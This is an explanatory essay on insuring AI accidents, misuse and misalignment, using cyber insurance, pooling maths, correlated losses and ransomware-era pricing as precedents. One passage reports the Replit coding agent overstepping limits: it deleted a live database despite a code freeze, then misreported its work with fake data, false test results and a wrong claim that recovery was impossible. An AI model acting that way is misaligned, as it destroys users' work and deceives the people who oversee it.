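# Insuring AI accidents, misuse and misalignment, and the lessons of cyber insurance

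## What makes a loss insurable?

AI insurance covers financial losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, or that people cause by using them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover against the declining accuracy of AI models since 2018, and that specialist policies for a wider range of AI errors followed in 2025. Other insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. The closest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers hacking, data theft and computer failure. Insurers in both markets face the much older problem of how to promise to pay for other people's losses and stay in business.

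### A small pool

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies each run a customer-service chatbot. Each company has a 2 per cent chance in any year of a chatbot error that costs it $100,000 in compensation to customers, and one company's error does not affect the chance of another's. Nobody can know which companies will have an error, but an insurer that covers all of them can expect about 20 claims a year.

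Each policy has a $10,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. The insurer therefore pays $90,000 per claim and expects to pay $1.8 million over the year, or $1,800 per policy. The premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher than that. A premium of $2,500 might include $1,800 for expected claims, $300 as a margin in case the year is bad or the estimate is wrong, and $400 for staff, reinsurance and profit. Each policy also has a $250,000 limit, the most the insurer will pay. If one company's error costs $1 million, that company recovers $250,000 and pays the other $750,000 itself.

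After the $400 is deducted, the insurer has $2.1 million for claims, enough to pay 23. The average is 20 claims a year, but about one year in five will have 24 or more. The insurer covers the shortfall from its capital, which is its own money. Its reserves are a separate fund for losses that have already happened but that it has not finished paying, since a lawsuit can take years to settle. For a very bad year, the insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of the year's total claims above $2.7 million, the insurer is protected from the 31st claim onwards and will need that protection about one year in eighty.

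An insurer can predict its claims reliably only if the pool is large. With *n* independent policies and a claim probability *p*, the number of claims averages *np*, and its standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a typical year strays from the average) is √(*np*(1−*p*)). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is √((1−*p*)/*np*), which shrinks as *n* grows, an effect known as the law of large numbers. If *p* is 2 per cent, the ratio for 10 companies is 221 per cent, so the insurer is gambling. For 1,000 companies it is 22 per cent, and for 100,000 about 2 per cent.

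Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re described it as a seeming paradox that an insurer has to build its own stability out of the uncertainties it takes on from others. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, added that the risks need not be identical or even strictly independent, as long as each new risk lowers the standard deviation relative to premium income. Even that looser condition fails if all 1,000 chatbots run on the same underlying model and one defect in it makes them all fail. The insurer would then owe $90 million against $2.5 million of premium.

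The policies in this pool provide liability cover, which pays when somebody else has a claim against the policyholder. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as destroyed data or a week without sales. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that businesses using AI need both. They rank contingent business interruption cover next in importance. It pays when a supplier's failure stops the policyholder's work. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in the answer, but the distinction between liability and first-party cover is standard.

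### Berliner's criteria

Insurance scholars still use the checklist from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and have applied it to cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and climate risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, lists nine criteria in three groups. The five actuarial criteria are that losses occur at random, the largest possible loss is manageable, the average loss is moderate, losses are frequent enough to pool, and the gap between what the client and the insurer know is not too wide. The two market criteria are that the premium is adequate and the coverage limits are acceptable. The two societal criteria are that the cover is consistent with public policy and that the law permits it.

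Leung and colleagues count eight, because their list has no separate entry for legal permission. They then compress the eight into six:

1. **Chance occurrence.** The loss has to be fortuitous, that is, a matter of chance from the policyholder's point of view. A company that knows its chatbot is quoting false prices and leaves it running has not had an accident.
2. **Assessable probability and severity.** The insurer needs some basis for the 2 per cent and the $100,000. Berliner's criteria of average loss and loss frequency fold in here.
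3. **Independence.** One client's loss should not make another's more likely. Restatements of Berliner usually treat this as part of randomness; it gets its own line in the shorter version.
4. **Bounded maximum loss.** The worst event has to leave the insurer solvent. Cover limits belong here, since a limit is the simplest way to bound a loss.
5. **Affordable premium.** The price has to cover the insurer's costs and still be one that clients will pay.
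6. **Absence of intent or moral hazard.** Insurance should not pay people for harm they chose to do, or make them careless. Leung and colleagues place most of Berliner's public-policy criterion here.

Berliner's criterion about unequal information covers two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, but the condensed six-part version names only moral hazard. Adverse selection therefore has to fall under assessable probability, because an insurer that cannot tell good clients from bad does not really know the odds of a loss for either.

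The textbook-style list in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) includes a condition that neither version states outright, that a loss be definite as to time, place, amount and cause. A warehouse fire meets this condition easily, but it is harder to meet when a model has been giving slightly worse answers for eight months. The list also says that a risk becomes more insurable the more of the conditions it meets, which seems the right way to read all of these checklists. Insurers do sell policies on risks that fail a criterion or two, but they charge more or set low limits.

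Jia and colleagues graded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) against the nine criteria. It did worst on the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap. Older AI systems built for one narrow task did better, because their errors are easier to predict and the law on them is clearer. The grading has little claims data behind it, and Jia and colleagues call it subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion.

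### Carelessness and self-selection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, once insured. Suppose a chatbot error would cost a company $100,000, and a checking service costing $3,000 a year lowers the annual chance of an error from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. The service is worth buying for an uninsured company, because it prevents $4,000 a year in expected losses. For a company insured with a $10,000 deductible, it prevents only $400, so the company cancels the service and the insurer's expected claims triple. The deductible would have to exceed $75,000 before the service was worth buying again, and the company would then bear more than three-quarters of the loss itself. Insurers therefore also attach conditions to their policies. For AI, Jia and colleagues suggest model audits, outside certification and duties to report problems.

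Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Suppose half the companies in the pool are careful, with a 1 per cent chance of an error, and half are careless, with a 3 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent and the premium still $2,500. A careful company pays $2,500 for cover that returns $900 in an average year, and may well decide to go without. If all the careful companies leave, the insurer collects $1.25 million from the other 500 and expects to pay them $1.35 million, before any expenses. If it then raises the premium, the safest of the remaining companies leave too.

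There is some evidence of this pattern in AI. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence decisions on corporate insurance in six countries. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover. This is only suggestive, because the survey recorded what people said they wanted and would pay. Adverse selection also arises from differences in risk that insurers cannot see, whereas they can ask about a past failure and charge for it.

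### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Intent matters to insurers because an insurable loss must happen by chance, and AI safety researchers also sort harms by intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks partly by "which actor, if any, has bad intent". With small changes of wording, its scheme gives three kinds of loss: accidents, misuse and misalignment. Osborne's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* includes much the same three in a list of what insurers could cover.

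An **AI accident** is harm that nobody intended, caused by an AI system failing in ordinary use. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy ruled out applications after travel, and it refused the refund. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. Trout and colleagues cite the case as an example of an AI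 system inventing a policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so it is unclear whether it ran on a modern language model. The loss is about as easy to insure as an AI loss could be, because it is a small liability claim from one customer over one wrong answer.

**AI misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes by using or manipulating an AI system. Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious beforehand but sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, as Fortune (2024) reported. The fraudsters intended the loss, but for Arup it was as much a matter of chance as a burglary, so their intent does not by itself make it uninsurable.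 It is less clear which kind of policy should cover it. According to Arup's statement in Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*, none of its internal systems were compromised, which makes the case look more like a confidence trick than a hack.

**Misalignment** is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer and user did not intend. Trout and colleagues give an example involving an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human supervision. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a program with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a ban on all changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway and, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, generated fake data and false test results. It also produced a message that the old data could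 not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

This loss can also be classed as an accident. Trout and colleagues define alignment failures broadly enough to include failing to understand what the user wanted. Shah and colleagues limit misalignment to cases where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" broadly, and they call the rest mistakes. The fake data looks like concealment, which favours misalignment. The false message about recovery could be misalignment or a mistake; Lemkin thought that the agent had either made it up or had no information about the recovery options. The loss fits the definition of an accident because nobody wanted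 the database gone and the tool failed while doing the job it was sold for. Under either classification, SaaStr had a first-party loss that happened by chance, and possibly a claim against Replit, which would then have turned to its own liability insurance.

### Who needs the cover

Trout and colleagues name three groups of buyers. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build on. Firms such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, turn those models into products. Deployers are the banks, hospitals and law firms that use the products. Arup fits none of these groups, since the AI in its case belonged to the criminals. Osborne's wider list of insurable parties includes third parties, so victims like Arup fit there.

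There are many thousands of deployers, roughly the number the chatbot pool needed, but three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three clients are too few for an insurer to average out their losses. Trout and colleagues therefore aim most of their proposals at firms downstream of the frontier developers, where there are enough policyholders to pool.

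## Why do correlated and deliberate losses resist pricing?

Many thousands of deployers are enough to pool, but only if their losses are mostly independent. The chatbot insurer could plan on about 20 claims a year because its clients' errors were independent. When losses share a cause, the number of claims is no longer predictable in this way. Deliberate losses are hard to price for a different reason, which is that their probability depends on what an opponent decides to do. A computer worm poses both problems at once, so they are easy to confuse.

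### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies, each with the same probability *p* of a loss during the year. Score a policy 1 if it has a loss and 0 if it does not. The variance of one score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is *p*(1−*p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus a covariance for every pair of policies, counted in both orders. If every pair has correlation *r*, each covariance is *rp*(1−*p*), and there are *n*(*n*−1) of them. The variance of the number of losses is therefore:

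*np*(1−*p*) + *n*(*n*−1)*rp*(1−*p*) = *np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*n*−1)*r*]

The bracket equals 1 if *r* is zero, as it would for independent policies, but grows with every new client if *r* is positive.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss, has expected losses of $100 million a year whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is about $10 million if losses are independent, but about $223 million if the correlation *r* between any two policies' losses is 0.05, because the variance is then about 501 times as large.

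A correlation of only 0.05 can come from a rare event that hits many clients at once. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 about 0.78 per cent of clients have a loss, and that in the remaining year a common failure raises the figure to 23 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but claims come to about $78 million in an ordinary year and $2.3 billion in the bad one. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) uses a model with the same division. Clients suffer separate interruptions in the standard regime, while in the stressed regime one cloud provider fails and all its users lose service at the same moment and for the same length of time.

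Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its claims in all but one year in 200. With independent losses, claims at that level are about $127 million, so the insurer needs $27 million beyond its expected claims. With the shared event it needs $2.2 billion. If investors want 8 per cent a year for putting that capital at risk, the capital costs about $210 per policy with independent losses and $17,700 with the shared event. Adding $10,000 for expected claims brings the premium, before expenses, to about $10,200 in the first case and $27,700 in the second. Many companies would rather go uninsured than pay $27,700 for cover that pays out an average of $10,000 a year.

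Selling more policies does not bring the price down, as the formula shows when *n* rises:

| Policies | Expected losses | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million (99%) | $2.4 million (243%) |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $3.1 million (31%) | $22 million (225%) |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million (10%) | $223 million (223%) |
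| 100,000 | $1 billion | $31 million (3%) | $2.2 billion (223%) |

The percentages give the standard deviation relative to expected losses. As the insurer adds clients, this ratio keeps shrinking if losses are independent, but if they are correlated it levels off at √(*r*(1−*p*)/*p*), here 222 per cent, and clients beyond the first thousand barely lower it. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) treats the cost of a mass event as proportional to the size of the portfolio, and finds that an insurer facing such events needs more policyholders before pooling works. This is compatible with the table, because extra clients average out the ordinary losses, but the insurer can pay for the shared loss only from the margin in its premiums and the capital behind it.

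Insurers can limit correlated losses by covering clients with different dependencies. If the same 10,000 policyholders were split evenly among five cloud providers, each with a separate one-in-a-hundred chance of a mass failure, the one-in-200-year bill would drop from $2.3 billion to about $550 million. Lopez and Nkameni derive underwriting rules for balancing a portfolio across providers, much as insurers of climate risks avoid covering too many buildings in one place. The method relies on having enough providers that fail independently, but AI deployers depend on only a few foundation models.

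### How correlated are cyber losses?

An insurer cannot easily learn *r* from its own claims. In the example above, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years pass without the shared event. The insurer would then have seen ten years of claims of about $78 million a year, with no visible correlation, and might conclude that it was overcharging.

Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, searched a database of 22,075 publicly reported operational losses from 1971 to 2009 and found 994 cyber cases. Only 16.8 per cent of these were related to a loss at another firm, and their average loss was less than half that of the other cases. These figures are mildly encouraging, but nearly four-fifths of the cases came from financial firms, the data end before most companies had moved to the cloud, and a count of related cases is weak evidence about a rare event with thousands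 of victims. The paper still lists correlation among the main obstacles to insuring cyber risk.

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguished correlation among a firm's own computers from correlation across firms. The first affects whether a firm wants insurance, and the second affects what the insurer has to charge. The paper estimated correlation from attacks on decoy computers. According to *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019), activity at 35 such sensors around the world tended to rise and fall together. The sensors recorded attacks rather than losses, so the data suggest a shared cause but do not show how large the resulting losses would be.

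Böhme and colleagues also simulated a much smaller pool of 200 clients, each with a 20 per cent chance of a $1 million loss. Expected losses are $40 million. If the losses are independent, a total of $100 million in a year is practically impossible, but with a correlation of 0.3 the insurer cannot ignore that risk.

### Heavy tails

So far every loss has cost $1 million. Real losses vary in size, and in cyber data a few very large ones account for most of the total cost. Among Biener and colleagues' 994 cases, the median loss was $1.9 million and the mean was $40.5 million. One case, the laundering of $13.3 billion through a Bank of China branch after employees had manipulated the bank's controls, makes up a third of the total. Many people would not call that a cyber loss, so the mean depends heavily on how "cyber loss" is defined.

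*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large loss shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (*θ*/*x*)^*α*, where *θ* is the smallest possible loss and *α* is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when the index is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite when it is 1 or below.

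The tail index matters when an insurer chooses a policy limit. Suppose the smallest loss is $100,000. If the index is 1.6, the average payment per claim is about $225,000 with a $1 million limit, $256,000 with a $10 million limit and $264,000 with a $100 million limit, so raising the limit adds little to the insurer's costs. If the index is 0.65, the same three limits give average payments of about $450,000, $1.25 million and $3 million, and the average grows without bound as the limit rises.

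An index of 0.65 is within the published range. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, similar to those for nuclear power accidents. They explain that the law of large numbers fails when the index is below 1, because the average loss keeps growing as observations accumulate. Pooling can then make large losses more likely. With two independent Pareto losses of this kind, an insurer that covers half of each is more likely to pay out over any given large amount than one that covers all of a single loss.

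Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, even though the amount of money in the world limits any real loss. They add that if modellers cut off the tail, their results can depend on where they cut it. Insurers write limits into their policies, which make the expected payment finite, so pooling works again as long as the losses are independent. The client bears any loss above the limit. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) proposes covering some of that remainder with a second policy that pays according to a measurable index instead of the actual loss.

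Researchers disagree about the tail index. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020, found that they were mostly of the infinite-mean type across business sectors, and warned that this could jeopardise insurability. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found an index well above 1, with a finite mean and an infinite variance. It concluded that cyber risk as a whole is insurable, though very high, in the same range as natural catastrophes. Biener and colleagues found a lighter tail for cyber losses than for other operational losses. Such disagreement is unsurprising because estimates of the index rest on few cases. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1 to 5 per cent of a sample, which for 994 losses is 10 to 50 cases.

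For an insurer protected by policy limits, the number of victims in one event matters more than the size of any single loss. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses and losses with a shared cause. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims. Event sizes plausibly followed a power law, with events ten times larger being five to seven times rarer. They extrapolate that an event a hundred times larger than the largest in those five years would occur about every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. They call this catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance.

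Their slope corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. The number of victims is therefore heavy-tailed, and a limit on each policy does not control that number. The 206-year figure is a long extrapolation from five years of data, and the method uses victim counts as a proxy for dollar losses.

### When the probability is a guess

Insurers also charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is. The chatbot premium included a single margin to cover both a bad year and a wrong estimate, but Biener and colleagues treat these as two separate loadings.

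The same pool of 10,000 policies shows why insurers charge for the possibility that their estimate is wrong. Suppose losses are independent, but the insurer thinks the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.5 per cent or 1.5 per cent. Its best estimate is still 1 per cent and expected losses are still $100 million, but actual losses will be close to either $50 million or $150 million. The standard deviation rises from $10 million to $51 million, and the capital requirement roughly triples.

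An error in the estimate affects every policy at once, as a shared event would, and in this example it is equivalent to a correlation of 0.0025. The insurer can reduce this error with better information, but not by adding clients. Competition makes the problem worse because, when several insurers estimate the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate tends to win the business.

Biener and colleagues report that insurers responded to uncertainty about cyber losses with high deductibles and low limits, which made the policies of little value to corporate risk managers. This uncertainty normally shrinks as claims accumulate, but it shrinks slowly if the risk changes while the insurer is measuring it. Trout and colleagues expect this with AI agents, because the length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months and loss records will lag behind.

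### Attackers who adapt

Unlike hurricanes, thieves, hackers and terrorists adapt to defences, so how often they cause losses depends on how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

Suppose a criminal group can attack one of two banks. An attack on the first would bring in $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of success, so it is worth $2 million on average. An attack on the second would bring in $4 million and has a 40 per cent chance of success, so it is worth $1.6 million. The group attacks the first bank. That bank then improves its security and halves the chance of success, so another attack on it would be worth only $1 million. The group turns to the second bank, which has changed nothing. If the second bank had never made a claim, an insurer that set premiums from past losses would have charged it the lowest rate.

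Economists call this displacement, and there is evidence of it in terrorism. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When modelling firms built terrorism models for insurers after the September 2001 attacks, they had little loss history, so they relied on expert judgement about targets and weapons, and in some cases on game theory. The results were much less certain than those for storms, which is one reason governments in several countries back terrorism cover.

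Displacement can also mislead an insurer about which precautions work. Suppose hackers carry out 100 successful attacks a year, always on the companies that are easiest to enter. Of 10,000 companies, half have a strong login system. The hackers attack only the other half, so the loss table shows a 2 per cent loss rate without the system and none with it. The insurer then offers nearly free cover to any company that installs the system, and every company does. Some hackers may give up, but if the rest find another way in and still complete 100 attacks a year, the insurer faces 100 losses after collecting almost no premium. The table was accurate for the previous year, but the system had protected its owners partly because other companies were easier to attack.

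How much this undermines pricing depends on the attacker. Böhme and colleagues distinguish opportunistic attackers, who use a standard method on many targets and do not care which ones succumb, from targeted attackers, who study one victim and tailor the attack. Probabilities describe opportunistic attacks fairly well, but for targeted attacks Böhme and colleagues recommend worst-case estimates and game theory. Even opportunistic attackers change their methods, and Böhme and colleagues consider old claims data of limited use because threats, weaknesses and defences all evolve quickly. Some attackers may also prefer insured victims, in which case selling a policy changes the probability of an attack.

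A client's risk can depend more directly on other companies' defences. The retailer Target suffered a large data breach in 2013 because of a security hole at one of its suppliers. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal named this problem "interdependent security" in a 2003 paper, which Böhme and Kataria (2006) cite in *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance*. An airline, for instance, can screen its own passengers' bags carefully and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline.

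Böhme and colleagues give a numerical version with two connected firms, each facing a possible loss of 4, which can be read as $4 million. A firm that spends $1 million on security has a 50 per cent chance of a breach of its own. A firm that spends $2 million has a 25 per cent chance. If a breach at either firm always spreads to the other, the average yearly cost to each, counting security and losses, is as follows:

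- **Both spend $1 million:** $4 million each.
- **Both spend $2 million:** $3.75 million each.
- **One spends $1 million and the other $2 million:** $3.5 million for the low spender and $4.5 million for the high spender.

Each firm is better off spending $1 million whatever the other does, so both end up paying $4 million when they could have paid $3.75 million. An insurer that covers only one of them cannot price the policy from that firm's security alone. It also needs to know about the other firm, which it has no contract with and which may be in another country. Böhme and colleagues found many theoretical papers on the subject but no measurement of the effect in a real network, so its size is unknown.

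### Why insurers can cover burglary

Correlation and intent are separate properties of a loss, and all four combinations occur:

| | Mostly separate losses | Losses with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | A chatbot misquotes a refund policy | A fire destroys a data centre that many companies use |
| **Deliberate act** | A burglar robs a house | A worm spreads through a common operating system |

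Accidents can be strongly correlated. In 2021 a fire at a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud cut off many customers at once. Some had kept their backups in the building that burned down. The fire was not deliberate, so even a perfect understanding of criminals would not have reduced an insurer's losses. Other accidents affect only one company. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* gives internal errors as an example of risks that are independent of other parties' risks and therefore suit classical actuarial methods.

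Losses from deliberate acts can also be nearly independent of each other. Böhme and Kataria give the example of insider attacks, in which an employee damages the employer's own systems. Such an attack may disable many computers in one firm but has little connection with losses at other firms. For an insurer with hundreds of corporate clients, this makes insider attacks more like warehouse fires than like worms, which can hit many clients at once.

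Home insurers routinely cover burglary, even though burglars choose their targets, avoid alarms and move to another street when one becomes difficult. Several features make this possible. A burglar has to be physically present and can rob only a few houses in a night, so no single person or gang can produce claims from a whole country at once. There are many burglars, and they mostly act without coordination, so their decisions average out much as accidents do. The value of the house's contents limits the loss. Methods of breaking in change slowly enough for last year's figures to be a fair guide to this year's, and an insurer can check for locks and alarms.

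Displacement is also less of a problem in burglary insurance. If an alarm sends a burglar from one insured house to another, the two policies may be wrongly priced relative to each other, but an insurer that covers both pays for one burglary either way. It can set a sound premium for the pool without predicting which house will be burgled. That premium can prove too low if burglars move from houses outside the pool to houses inside it, or find a method that works on every lock.

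Software makes a universal method much more likely. Böhme and colleagues note that widely used programs share weaknesses, and that attackers can automate an attack and send it to many firms at the same time. A worm therefore isn't limited, as a burglar mainly is, by the time each victim takes. The Arup fraud was closer to burglary, because it was prepared for a single company. An insurer could pool such frauds while each still took separate preparation, but would have less reason to treat them as independent if AI agents could run thousands at once.

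## How did cyber insurers handle losses that hit many clients at once?

Cyber insurers cover some worms, ransomware campaigns and cloud failures, although each can hit thousands of clients at once. They manage this risk mainly by limiting what they pay for a shared event and passing part of the remaining risk to reinsurers and investors. They tightened their terms sharply after 2019, when ransomware caused heavy losses at several of the largest insurers.

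### From data breaches to ransomware

Insurers sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s, as liability cover for companies that did business online. Demand grew after 2003, when a California law began to require companies to tell residents if hackers had taken their personal data. Other states copied it, and a company that lost customer records now had to pay for letters, call centres and lawyers. According to *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), insurers were also excluding such costs from ordinary commercial policies, which pushed companies towards separate cover.

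A cyber policy now usually combines liability cover, for lawsuits and regulators' investigations, with first-party cover, for the costs of investigating an incident and restoring data, income lost during an outage and, in many policies, ransom payments. Large companies mostly buy a standalone policy. Many smaller ones get a little cyber cover through an endorsement, which is an addition to a standard business policy.

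The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, collects figures from insurers every year. The figures below come from its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, using the 2021 edition for the years to 2020 and the 2025 edition for most later years. Figures for 2025 come from *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), and the loss ratios (claims as a percentage of premiums) for 2022 and 2023 come from the American Academy of Actuaries. The chatbot insurer, which expected to pay $1,800 of each $2,500 premium in claims, had an expected loss ratio of 72 per cent.

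| Year | Premiums, US insurers | Premiums including foreign insurers | Policies in force, US insurers | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.67 billion | – | 2.11 million | – |
| 2017 | $1.89 billion | – | 2.60 million | – |
| 2018 | $2.03 billion | – | 3.00 million | – |
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | – | 3.31 million | 44.6% (20 largest groups) |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | $4.07 billion | 4.02 million | 66.9% (20 largest groups) |
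| 2021 | $4.83 billion | $6.54 billion | 3.75 million | – |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | $9.69 billion | 3.91 million | 40–50% |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | $9.84 billion | 4.37 million | 40–50% |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | $9.14 billion | 4.37 million | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $7.46 billion | $9.46 billion | 5.84 million | 53% |

Between 2020 and 2022, US insurers' premiums rose 2.6-fold while the number of policies fell by about 3 per cent, so companies were paying far more per policy.

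### The price cycle

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Around 2019 criminals also began to steal the files and threaten to publish them, so a good backup no longer solved the problem. In 2020 the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, was 98 per cent at AXA, 101 per cent at AIG and 106 per cent at CNA, all among the seven largest cyber insurers in the United States. These figures exclude what the insurers paid their own staff and brokers.

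In the surge, criminals mostly attacked companies separately rather than through a single event like a worm. But a method that worked on one company worked on many others, and the insurers' estimate of the odds of a loss proved too low on every policy in the same year. In the pool of 10,000 policies, that kind of error had the same effect as correlation between losses.

Insurers raised prices first. NAIC cites a survey of brokers who saw increases of 10 to 30 per cent in late 2020, and an average rise of 18 per cent at renewal in early 2021. Insurers also cut limits for some industries from $10 million to $5 million and raised retentions (deductibles). Many added a ransomware sublimit, which caps payment for ransomware losses below the policy's overall limit. For example, a client with an $8 million ransomware loss would have recovered $7.9 million under a policy with a $10 million limit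 and a $100,000 retention. Under a new policy with a $500,000 retention and a $2.5 million ransomware sublimit, the client would recover $2.5 million, and the policy would probably cost more.

Applicants also had to show that they had certain security controls. Currat and colleagues list multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), software that monitors each computer for signs of intrusion, and networks divided so that an intruder cannot reach everything. Some underwriters began scanning applicants' networks instead of relying on questionnaires.

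Once claims were under control, high prices attracted competitors. The broker Marsh's global price index has fallen since the third quarter of 2023, according to Dyson (2026), and insurers have widened their cover to win clients. After a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month in 2025, they developed policies for small suppliers that lose sales when a large customer shuts down. Rosanes (2026) reports in *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* that US prices had levelled off by December 2026. The rating agency S&P expects that they may rise in the second half of 2027, while European insurers remain under pressure.

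Losses have meanwhile been rising. US insurers received 56,323 claims in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024, and the loss ratio was the highest since the ransomware surge. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) describes a further rise in the incidents businesses report. The number of policies jumped in 2025, but most of the new ones were endorsements, which make up 63 per cent of policies and only 4 per cent of premiums. US insurers' premiums grew largely because one insurer moved business from an offshore company to an American one, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026).

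A loss ratio of 53 per cent would be comfortable for an insurer of independent chatbot errors, but it is harder to interpret when one event can hit many clients. The insurer with 10,000 correlated policies was not overcharging, yet its loss ratio in an ordinary year was only 28 per cent ($78 million in claims on $277 million in premiums). Nobody knows how low the ratio should be in an ordinary year for cyber insurance, so several years at 40 to 50 per cent do not show that premiums are high enough to cover a catastrophic year.

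### Limiting a shared loss

Some policies set separate terms for events that hit many companies. Chubb, the largest cyber insurer in the United States, offers an endorsement that distinguishes incidents confined to a client and its business partners from "widespread events", which reach unrelated companies through a common cause. A widespread event can have its own limit, retention and coinsurance (the percentage of the loss that the client bears). A related endorsement lowers the payout if the client has left a known software flaw unfixed for too long.

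The earlier example of 10,000 correlated policies shows why an insurer would want this. Suppose the insurer pays each client at most $250,000, instead of $1 million, for a loss from a common failure. Claims in the bad year drop from $2.3 billion to about $630 million, and the capital the insurer must hold beyond expected claims drops from $2.2 billion to about $550 million. The premium, before expenses, falls from $27,700 to about $12,750. Clients keep full cover for their own separate incidents but bear three-quarters of the loss when a common failure hits them.

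Such terms give the insurer a reason to call an incident widespread and the client a reason to deny it. Currat and colleagues cite Chubb's own warning that unclear definitions of systemic events could lead to costly litigation.

Insurers also restrict cover for losses caused by a supplier's failure, which is how one incident usually reaches many clients. This cover, called contingent business interruption, is not standard in cyber policies and often applies only to suppliers named in the policy. A company may be covered if its main cloud provider fails, but not if the failure is at a smaller firm that provider relies on.

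Insurers use exclusions for the largest events. Many policies exclude failures of infrastructure such as electricity grids and undersea cables. A company can claim for sales lost because hackers disabled its own computers, but generally not for sales lost because of a regional blackout. Clients understand these exclusions poorly, according to Currat and colleagues. Insurers exclude war for a similar reason, though it is harder to decide whether a cyberattack counts as war than whether a power grid has failed.

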